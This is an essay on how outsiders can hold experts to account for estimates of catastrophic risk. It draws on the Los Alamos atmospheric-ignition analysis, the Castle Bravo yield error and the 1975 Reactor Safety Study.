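# Holding experts to account for their estimates of catastrophic risk

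## Why outsiders struggle to check an estimate of catastrophic risk

Reactors, particle accelerators, laboratories that handle dangerous germs and the most capable AI systems all carry some chance, usually small, of causing harm on a very large scale. Governments and companies ask specialists to estimate that chance. The specialists are often the people who built the facility or system, or colleagues who trained alongside them, and those who would suffer if the estimate were wrong can seldom check it. Holding experts to account is therefore difficult partly because outsiders have to judge a calculation they cannot follow. It is also an institutional problem of deciding who may question the experts and what happens to those whose estimates were badly wrong.

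A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm so large that nobody can compensate for it or undo it, from mass death to human extinction. A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that a catastrophe will happen, such as one in ten million per reactor per year, or a verbal judgement of that probability, such as "negligible". The *expert community* behind an estimate is the group of specialists who share the training, models and vocabulary that went into it, and who usually review one another's work.

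People use the word *accountability* for almost anything they like about good government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can then ask questions and dispute the answers before it passes judgement. The actor may face consequences, which range from a fine or a veto to a ruined reputation. These need not follow in every case, but they must be possible. Otherwise, Bovens writes, there is only "non-committal provision of information".

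On this definition, transparency is not enough. A laboratory that posts a long risk assessment on its website has informed the public but has not answered to anyone. Accountability also concerns what actors have already done. Bovens adds that people may be more careful beforehand if they expect to answer for their actions, but that expectation depends on a forum that will still exist afterwards and will know that something went wrong.

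### The argument step by step

The case for thinking that outsiders cannot hold experts to account for estimates of catastrophic risk runs as follows.

1. The estimate rests on models, data and terms that only insiders command. An outsider can read the conclusion but cannot tell whether the premises are true or whether they support it.
2. The few people able to check it share the training of those who made it, and often their funders and career prospects too.
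3. Catastrophes of the relevant kind are rare or have never happened, so there is almost no record by which to score the estimate.
4. The public can therefore neither test the estimate nor penalise an error in it. The explanation reaches people who cannot question it, and the consequences never arrive.

The shortage of records makes it hard to choose between even very different estimates. Suppose one team of engineers puts the chance of a disaster at a plant at 1 in 10,000 per year, a rival team puts it at 1 in 1,000,000, and thirty years pass without a disaster. The probability of that outcome was about 0.997 under the first estimate and about 0.99997 under the second. Since it was only about 1.003 times as likely under the second, thirty years of experience give an outsider almost no basis for choosing between two estimates that differ a hundredfold.

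Even a disaster would not strictly refute either team's estimate. A single event can disprove a forecast only if the forecaster gave it a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. An outsider can instead score a long series of forecasts by checking whether the events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. Verbal estimates are even harder to check. Fischhoff gives the example of Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, whose board had told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". Kent asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

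### Questions that science cannot answer

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the public's lack of training was only part of the problem. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

One of his examples concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Confirming an effect that small by direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million at 60 per cent.

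Reactor accidents were another of Weinberg's examples. Engineers draw a tree of the component failures that could lead to a catastrophe, assign a known failure rate to each, and combine them into a total of perhaps 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg called such calculations "obviously suspect". Nobody can prove that the tree includes every way the plant might fail, and nobody can measure so small a rate directly, since that would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that would be weak evidence, because if the estimate were exactly right, the fleet would have one catastrophe on average but about a 37 per cent chance of none.

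Weinberg's category is loose. It includes the behaviour of individual people, where the difficulty is variability, and the choice of priorities within science, where the difficulty is values. A letter in reply, also headed *Science and Trans-Science* and published in the same journal, *Minerva*, complained that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with others that it cannot answer yet. The complaint matters for accountability because an outsider can reasonably demand more research on a question that science cannot answer yet, while more research on one it can never answer may only make a guess look better founded.

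A single problem can include both questions that science can settle and questions that it can't. Weinberg wrote that all experts agreed a catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, unless the plant had further defences. But people with sound credentials disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Scientists were reluctant to admit when they had moved beyond what science could settle. In the bitter dispute over low-level radiation between John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin and most nuclear scientists, neither side would say that the question was unresolvable.

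When a question is trans-scientific, insiders cannot test the answer either, so their advantage over the public is smaller than their confidence suggests. Weinberg still saw value in expertise on such questions, since specialists know a great deal that borders on them. But he held that their first duty is to say where science ends, and that beyond this point the public has a right to join the debate. He also thought that public debate had done some good. American reactors had containment shells, while Soviet engineers, who faced no public questioning, had until recently left them off their pressurised-water reactors because they considered the accident the shells were meant to contain incredible. Weinberg allowed that an influential American advisory committee on reactor safety could explain the difference, but he thought the public's access to the debate mattered too. The newer Soviet reactors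 did have the shells, though he found it hard to judge from outside how far the American debate had influenced that change.

### How a specialist language limits the questions

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how Carol Cohn studied the insiders' vocabulary. In 1984 she joined 47 other college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy, then spent a year at the university centre on defence technology and arms control. The insiders were civilians who moved between government, universities and think tanks and worked out the theory behind American nuclear policy. She went to their lectures, interviewed their students and learned to speak as they did.

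Much of the language was euphemism. An attack on cities was a "countervalue" attack and dead civilians were "collateral damage". Her main claim is that the concepts themselves referred to weapons, which left no way to raise questions about people. Changing the words would not fix that. She quotes an argument about a world in which each side has only single-warhead missiles. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one enemy silo, so whoever strikes first uses two missiles for every one destroyed and finishes with fewer. The conclusion was that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." The reasoning is valid if one counts only surviving missiles, but that count leaves out the country on which perhaps a thousand warheads have just fallen.

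Cohn also experimented with asking her questions in plain English. However well informed the questions were, the men responded as though she were ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their terms, they gave her long and careful answers, but she could not use those terms to say what she had come to say. Anyone who spoke of "peace" sounded like an activist. The nearest respectable phrase was "strategic stability", which meant a balance between numbers and types of weapons. As she grew more fluent, she also grew less frightened of nuclear war, and could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

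This is one observer's account of one institution, and Cohn does not set out to show that any particular estimate was wrong. Her account is persuasive partly because she liked the strategists and found many of them intelligent, humorous and decent. Experts can exclude outsiders without anyone acting in bad faith. An obvious remedy is for outsiders to learn the field, but her story suggests that those who do may end up asking the insiders' questions. One of her footnotes shows how much the vocabulary could hide. For a "surgically clean" strike on an opponent's weapons, one official body projected between 2 and 20 million immediate deaths, a 1975 Defense Department study put the fatalities at 18.3 million, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, using other assumptions, arrived at 50 million. A citizen who heard only the words "surgically clean" could not have guessed this range or asked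 about the assumptions behind it.

### The case for numbers and the case for insulated experts

The historian Theodore Porter (1996) gives a reason to be more hopeful. In *Culture of Objectivity*, he argues that tacit knowledge works best inside close-knit groups, while people need explicit rules and figures to convince a wider public. He calls quantification "a technology of distance". On this view, experts use numbers because outsiders have stopped taking their word, not because they want to shut outsiders out.

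Porter's *Trust in Numbers* describes professions that would have preferred to keep using their judgement, and Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) retells several of its cases. American accountants drew up their own standards to fend off rules that others would have imposed. One of them, Walter Wilcox, protested in 1941 that cost figures "give a false impression of accuracy". French state engineers helped decide which railways the government should fund, and they came under too much political pressure to rely on deference to their opinion.

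The argument for stating risks as numbers is strong when the risk is catastrophic. If an engineer says only that a plant is safe, a critic has nothing specific to check. If the engineer puts the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10 million a year and shows the failure rates behind that figure, a critic can ask where each rate came from, compare it with experience at other plants, and look for a sequence of failures that the engineer left out. A figure can also correct a mistaken impression of a risk. In October 2005, as fears of bird flu grew, a survey asked two groups how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said about 10 per cent. Technology specialists, who served as an intelligent lay audience, gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that they had probably seen the experts' alarm and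 inferred a high probability from it. The press coverage never gave the experts' figure. If it had, the public could have understood the warning better and judged the officials more fairly when no pandemic came.

Porter's thesis explains why people trust numbers, but it doesn't show that they should. People may repeat a figure widely without the reasoning behind it. Members of the effective altruism movement try to do the most good they can, and they worry a good deal about human extinction. Cooke complains that some of them uncritically accept a published table of extinction probabilities and make large life decisions based on it. The whole argument behind an estimate may also be mistaken, and the chance of that can easily be larger than the estimated probability.

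Two American legal scholars argue instead that outsiders should have less influence over risk assessment. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm and legislators' reaction to it push regulators to spend huge sums on tiny risks while larger ones go untreated. He proposed giving a small corps of career civil servants with experience in several agencies the authority to set priorities and some protection from daily politics. Cass Sunstein offered a psychological explanation in *Probability Neglect* (2002), arguing that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people respond to how bad it is and hardly at all to how likely it is. In one laboratory study he cited, people would pay almost as much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock as to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

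If lay people judge risks that way, giving them more control introduces new errors, and people die as a result, because money spent on a vivid but remote hazard can't be spent on a deadlier one that attracts less attention. Weinberg supported public debate, but he had seen that discussing an unlikely reactor failure in public made it seem more plausible than the engineers had intended, and that safety systems multiplied in response. Insulating experts from public control might even make them franker, since Fischhoff observes that many hide their uncertainty because they expect to be punished for admitting it.

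The weak point in the case for shielding experts' estimates from outsiders is the assumption that there is a sound probability for the public to neglect. There is one for car accidents, but on trans-scientific questions the experts' figure is itself a judgement. The case for shielding it then depends on whether experts make such judgements better than other people do.

### Whether experts judge risks better

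Surprisingly few empirical studies have compared experts with lay people as judges of risk. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) reviewed the nine that had in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately.

The common belief that experts judge risk better than lay people rests mainly on a 1985 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues. It asked 15 experts and three lay groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a business and professional club) to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. But the instructions asked about "risk" without making clear that death rates were the standard, so lay people may have been rating dread or control as well as deaths. It is also unclear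 what the experts were expert in. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that the panel included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist, and that differences of age, gender and education between the groups could explain the result. They add that the other eight studies recorded disagreement between experts and lay people without finding out who was right.

Some of the same reviewers later ran an experiment meant to give experts a fair test. They asked life insurance underwriters, who work with the risk of death, to estimate how common and how lethal various hazards were, and compared their answers with students' answers. Both groups ranked the hazards in roughly the right order but overestimated the figures. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more likely one cause of death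 was than another, though both groups underestimated the differences.

Wright and colleagues attribute the disappointing performance to the conditions in which people learn to make judgements. Experts do well when the task resembles their daily work and when they find out soon and often whether they were right. American weather forecasters meet both conditions, and their probability estimates are excellent. Underwriters do not, because a policy may run for twenty years before it turns out to be a mistake, and senior underwriters train junior ones by checking how closely the juniors agree with them. Wright and colleagues add that experts judging major hazards in the nuclear industry may get no feedback at all. An earlier survey of expert judgement in general, which two of them worked on, fits this pattern. Six of the studies it covered had found good performance and nine had found poor performance.

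Sceptics sometimes draw stronger conclusions from these results than the results support. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, concludes that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. That cannot be true of weather forecasters, and most of the nine studies did not measure accuracy, so they cannot show that experts have no advantage. The comparisons also mostly involved familiar hazards. Rae and Alexander conclude, more usefully, that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only on local causal mechanisms that people understand well. An outsider therefore has good reason to believe an engineer's explanation of how a particular valve fails, but much less reason to believe the same engineer's estimate of the chance that the whole plant will melt down.

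This counts against Breyer's proposal in the area where catastrophic risks lie. When experts get little feedback on their estimates, questions from outsiders are among the few ways left to correct them, and insulating the experts would remove those questions. Porter's case is also a little weaker. Breaking a probability into parts gives critics something to inspect and makes the resulting figures more consistent with one another, but it may not make them more accurate. In a test that Wright and colleagues report, researchers calculated probabilities from people's estimates of the parts, and the results were no more accurate than the same people's direct guesses. Sunstein's point about lay judgement is almost unaffected, since nothing in the nine studies shows that the public is good at making such estimates either.

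### Judging the experts instead of the estimate

An outsider who cannot assess an estimate might still assess the people who made it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: the arguments each gives, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' appraisals of them (including their formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's guide for legislators, *Expertise and public policy*, turns much the same items into questions for deciding which expert to believe when one cannot judge the claims directly.

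Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of the five cues a novice can use to judge experts. A novice cannot say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people can conclude that the astronomer has expertise without learning astronomy themselves. This cue fails almost completely for catastrophic risks. No observation on a single day can show whether a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and after human extinction nobody would be left to check. Outsiders can still look at the experts' record on lesser matters, such as component failures and near misses, but a good record there is only indirect evidence about the rare event.

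Agreement among experts fails when they are not independent, and Goldman shows why with a piece of probability theory. Suppose expert X affirms some claim H. The news should raise a novice's odds on H by the ratio between the chance that X would say so if H were true and the chance that X would say so if H were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds go up further by this factor:

P(Y affirms H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y affirms H, given that X does and H is false)

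An expert's agreement with a colleague adds no evidence if the expert is just as likely to agree whether or not the colleague is right. Suppose ten experts are each three times as likely to call a reactor safe when it is safe as when it is not. If they all call it safe and reached their views independently, their agreement multiplies the odds of safety by 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000. If nine of them follow the tenth, it multiplies the odds by only 3. A small community that works from the same model of the same reactor lies somewhere between those extremes, and a novice has little means of telling where. Credentials have the same weakness, because the people who award them belong to the community whose judgement is in doubt.

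Outsiders can learn somewhat more from experts' arguments. Goldman grants that a novice can rarely follow an expert's reasoning well enough to be convinced by it directly, but thinks that watching a debate can help. If one side answers every objection and the other does not, that is some evidence that the first side knows more. This evidence can mislead, since a smooth, well-coached speaker can give the same impression, and telling a real answer from an evasive one takes some knowledge of the subject. A debate also requires an opponent who knows the field and is free to speak, and there may be no such person in a secret weapons programme or a small circle of colleagues. Outsiders can occasionally judge a premise first-hand, as sheep farmers in Cumbria did when they corrected government scientists about fallout from Chernobyl.

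The remaining cue is an expert's interests and biases, which are often the easiest for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that finding without any training in oncology. But the cue works by comparing experts whose interests differ. When a whole field owes its funding or prospects to the project under assessment, every qualified expert has a similar stake, and Goldman admits that novices will struggle to detect such a bias or decide how much to discount for it.

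## Nuclear weapon tests: one correct estimate and one wrong one, both made in secret

Goldman's cues can help only a novice who knows that experts have made an estimate. The public did not know that experts had made estimates about the first American nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, had to judge whether the explosion could set the Earth's atmosphere on fire. They correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954 physicists at the same laboratory had to predict the power of a new kind of hydrogen bomb, and their prediction was badly wrong.

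### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski (*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, 2023). They were already discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan, where his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, was on holiday.

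Bethe worked on the problem in the meantime. He described the episode in a 1991 interview that the journalist John Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon persuaded Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the question to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own.

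The reassuring answer rests on comparing two rates, because a fire spreads only if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than they lose heat. In extremely hot air the electrons give off radiation, which escapes instead of keeping the air hot because air is transparent. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* summarises the secret 1946 report in which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument. They found that the losses exceeded the energy from fusing nitrogen at every temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that the nuclei reacted whenever they met. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but reaching those would have taken bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, light colliding with the hot electrons, a process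 called Compton scattering, would have carried off more of their energy.

Bethe (1946) had already given the public a simpler version that March, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Several scientists had written to ask him how the Sun could sustain a nuclear reaction if air and water could not. He answered that the Sun's temperature falls so gradually from centre to surface that radiation has great difficulty getting out, whereas a bomb heats only a small volume, which the radiation leaves almost at once. He estimated that the air or water around a bomb reaches roughly 1 million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of the Sun. Even at 20 million degrees, the most probable reactions would fall short of replacing the lost heat by a factor of at least 10²⁶. As a separate check, he pointed out that the elements common in air and water are also common in stars, which would have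 used them up if they reacted readily at such temperatures.

The secret report expressed less confidence than the public article. Bethe told his readers that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", although he insisted on a fresh analysis before anyone tested an improved bomb. The report ended by mentioning a remote possibility of the air burning in some more complicated way. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, who discusses these caveats in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent (2003)), still thinks the report ruled out the danger fairly definitively. Teller himself told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

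### Three in a million

The best-known estimate of the risk, three in a million, comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. She reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

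Kent notes that the secret report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one, so it is hard to see what calculation could have produced the number. He still infers that Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary. Bethe thought it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, which would explain why Compton kept worrying. The magazine Nautilus is more sceptical of Buck's account, because many of the remarks she attributed to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. It is therefore unclear how much of the interview took place. The number was not the physicists' finding, whether Compton guessed it or Buck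 misunderstood him.

The government kept the 1946 report classified until 1973, so for fourteen years after Buck's article the public could read her number but not the analysis that would have discredited it. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the Bulletin and warned of a runaway reaction. Bethe replied in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Like Dudley, he opposed nuclear war, but he objected to using a false claim to argue against it.

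Bethe was right, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that even a claim of impossibility depends on the argument for it. Dudley had muddled some of the physics, but his letter at least made the experts look again. At the government's request, the director of Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, reassessed the danger and called it completely impossible, in a letter that Inside Science reports was classified. In 1979 two Livermore physicists published a full analysis in an open journal. They found that the oceans could burn only if they held about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

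### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, the energy of 6 to 7 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The test remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

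The mistake concerned the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Lithium has two main forms, or isotopes. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the device was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the designers expected it to contribute to the explosion. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but it also reacted. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that it contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The designers' model left out this reaction, so they could have done all their arithmetic correctly and still reached the wrong answer.

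Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached inhabited islands within hours. The Americans evacuated the people of Rongelap and Utirik after the exposure had begun. About 665 islanders received excessive doses. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* records that the health effects were serious and lasting, and that Rongelap became uninhabitable. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which the Americans had failed to notice. Its crew suffered nausea, headaches and diarrhoea, and some days later their skin blistered and their hair fell out. Several lived for decades, but many died in their fifties or sixties of cancers attributed to the exposure, according to Larson's *The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test Was One of the United States’ Deadliest*.

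President Eisenhower brought Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to a press conference on 31 March. Eisenhower introduced the subject by remarking on "some slight interest" in the tests, according to the White House transcript, *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference* (1954). Strauss had just returned from the Pacific. Footage Farm's newsreel *Atomic Energy Lewis L. Strauss on Bravo Hydrogen Bomb Test & Radioactivity* (1954) shows him explaining that the president had authorised him to release only the parts of his report that would not compromise national security. He denied that the test had ever been out of control. He said the yield had been about double the calculated estimate, and that this was a reasonable margin of error for a totally new weapon.

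A reporter could not judge that defence without knowing why the estimate had failed. An error that large could have come from ordinary uncertainty that the laboratory had allowed for in its safety plans, or from the designers misunderstanding their fuel. Information about the fallout also came slowly. When Strauss finally published some, he recalled saying in December that his staff were still studying it and that he hoped to publish something later (Strauss, in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*). The public knew what it did largely because the Lucky Dragon had sailed home to Japan, where American secrecy rules did not apply. The outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

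### What an outsider could have known

Someone without a security clearance who had learned of both predictions beforehand would have had sensible reasons to trust the wrong one, the Bravo estimate. Eminent physicists supported both predictions, and outsiders could not inspect the models or data behind either. But the Bravo estimate drew on more experience. In 1942 nobody had ever exploded a nuclear weapon, whereas by 1954 Los Alamos had been testing them for nine years. Its scientists had also spent much longer on the Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion.

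Ord uses Bravo to question the earlier success. He argues that people should have demanded less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation, yet the same community later made such an error in a somewhat similar calculation. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* replies that Bethe, Teller and Oppenheimer took the danger seriously and went over the calculations together. Ord's comparison also leaves out a difference between the two problems. To predict a yield, the designers had to count every important source of energy. For the ignition argument, the physicists needed only to show that losses exceeded gains, and they deliberately overstated the gains. Evidence from stars also gave the argument some independent support.

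Still, both calculations depended on physicists knowing which nuclear reactions mattered, and Bravo showed they could miss one. Only people who could read the calculations could see how much less vulnerable the ignition argument was to such an omission. The 1946 report also came a year after the first test, so even its eventual release did not give the public the exact calculation the physicists had relied on in July 1945.

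Sometimes the government kept even the question secret for decades. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947), a ten-page Los Alamos report by the physicist Frederick Reines, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the world's air. The public copy has markings from two declassification reviews in 2024.

### The case for secrecy and the review it allowed

The wartime physicists had strong reasons for silence. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and a public debate about igniting the atmosphere would have revealed that the United States was working on one. Ord explains that the feasibility of a bomb was itself among the most valuable secrets, because other governments that learned of it would know that a vast investment would pay off. Even small clues could reveal a lot. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists had stopped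 publishing and inferred that an American project existed. After the war, the American government removed a sentence about a technical problem in reactors from its official history of the bomb, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions realized that the problem was important.

But secrecy kept out critics much better than it kept out spies. Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages on the bomb, and historians often estimate that these saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Some Soviet officials knew far more about the work at Los Alamos than members of Congress or American physicists outside the project. The case for secrecy was also weaker for some questions than for others. Bethe's 1946 article used ordinary nuclear theory and the physics of stars to explain why the air would not burn, and other physicists could check most of it without learning how to build a bomb. Checking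 the Bravo prediction would have required knowing the composition of the fuel, which was what a rival would have wanted to learn.

Some review was possible without publishing anything. Ord suggests that the wartime project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining risk was too large. A separate team of cleared physicists could also have worked on the ignition problem from scratch, to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. Konopinski did take a second look at the problem, but Teller had assigned him the work, and both men belonged to the original group.

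Ord's own history gives some reason to think that separate teams would have helped. The American programme went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, until British scientists pointed out that the slow-neutron design would fizzle. The Americans corrected a British mistake about whether graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists made a similar mistake and had nobody to correct it, so they continued to depend on heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

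A second team might not have corrected the Bravo prediction. If its members had learned from the same colleagues that lithium-7 could be ignored, their agreement would have added little, as Goldman's formula shows. They would have had to ask what evidence supported the assumption. Experts with security clearance also cannot decide for everyone else how much risk is acceptable. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for all humanity whether the checks on the first bomb were good enough. Elected representatives with clearance could have taken some part in that decision. Two members of the congressional committee on atomic energy did visit the evacuated Marshall Islanders and hold hearings, but they did not arrive until two weeks after the Bravo test. They reported that some islanders had received far more radiation than the accepted limits.

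## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the review that corrected it

The designers of the Bravo bomb left a reaction out of their model, and an engineer who estimates the risk from a nuclear reactor can similarly overlook a way for the plant to fail. In 1972, the year Weinberg called such estimates "obviously suspect", the US Atomic Energy Commission began the most ambitious one anyone had attempted. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the older agency's regulatory work in January 1975, issued the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Unlike the weapons physicists, Rasmussen's team published its work, so outsiders could criticize it.

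### How to calculate the chance of an accident that has never happened

The method that Weinberg described, which combines the failure rates of a plant's components, is called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts begin with an *event tree*, which starts from something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a small pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit breaks once in 100 years of operation. Pumps should then supply emergency water, but they fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. If they fail, the fuel melts. The containment building then holds the radioactive material nine times out of ten.

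| Emergency water | Containment | Calculation | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.01 × 0.9999 | About 1 in 100; the core survives |
| Fails | Holds | 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | 9 in 10 million; a melt with little release |
| Fails | Fails | 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million; a melt with a large release |

Together, the last two rows give a rate of one core melt in a million years. Engineers can calculate this rate without waiting that long because pipes and pumps fail often enough for them to count the failures.

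The figure for the pumps comes from a *fault tree*, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. If each fails once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But suppose one pump failure in ten is a *common-cause failure*, meaning that its cause, such as a fire or a shared wiring fault, disables both pumps. The plant then loses both about once in 900 attempts, and the chance of a melt rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 90,000. An analyst who ignored common-cause failures here would underestimate the chance of a melt by a factor of about eleven.

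### What the sponsors hoped to hear

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it wanted the Reactor Safety Study partly to undo the effect of an earlier study. In 1957, one of its laboratories had estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. The estimated consequences were even worse in a 1965 update because reactors had grown.

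In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the regulator's historian, Wellock (2021), describes two attempts to include a reassuring accident probability in that update. One contractor had so little operating data that it could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another method produced estimates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 trillion. The commission did not release the update.

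Meanwhile, reactors were becoming harder to defend without estimating the probability of a disaster. Weinberg recalled that experts had relied on the containment building to keep even the worst accident from harming anyone outside. In 1966 they realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break out of the building. From then on they had to argue that a disaster was possible but extremely unlikely.

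One senior official hoped that Rasmussen's study would "bury" the 1957 report. James Ramey, perhaps the most influential commissioner, had a section added that compared reactors with cars, aircraft and other everyday dangers. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects. That September he told a congressional committee to expect results "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

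Interests like these are among the signs Goldman tells novices to look for. Yet the calculation contradicted the sponsors' expectations. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, and Wellock writes that the results were a revelation even to Rasmussen. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common causes, rather than from the large ruptures that had worried regulators. Working through thousands of failure rates had forced the team to give up a figure that its field had repeated for years, which is good evidence for Porter's view of numbers.

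### Reactors and meteorites

The final study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. They examined two plants in detail, using techniques that the Defense Department and NASA had developed over the previous decade, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across all 100. The most likely kind of melt would kill nobody nearby, since a disaster also required a large release, unfavourable weather and many people downwind. The team calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

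Most readers saw only the executive summary. It estimated that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would hit an American population centre. Earthquakes would kill that many once in 50 years and air crashes once in 2,000 years. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident and 1 in 2 million for lightning.

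The nuclear figures counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A footnote explained this, but the graph axes were labelled only "Fatalities". In a separate table, the team estimated that an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which could come to several thousand in all. For an accident of the same probability, the team predicted fewer than ten early deaths.

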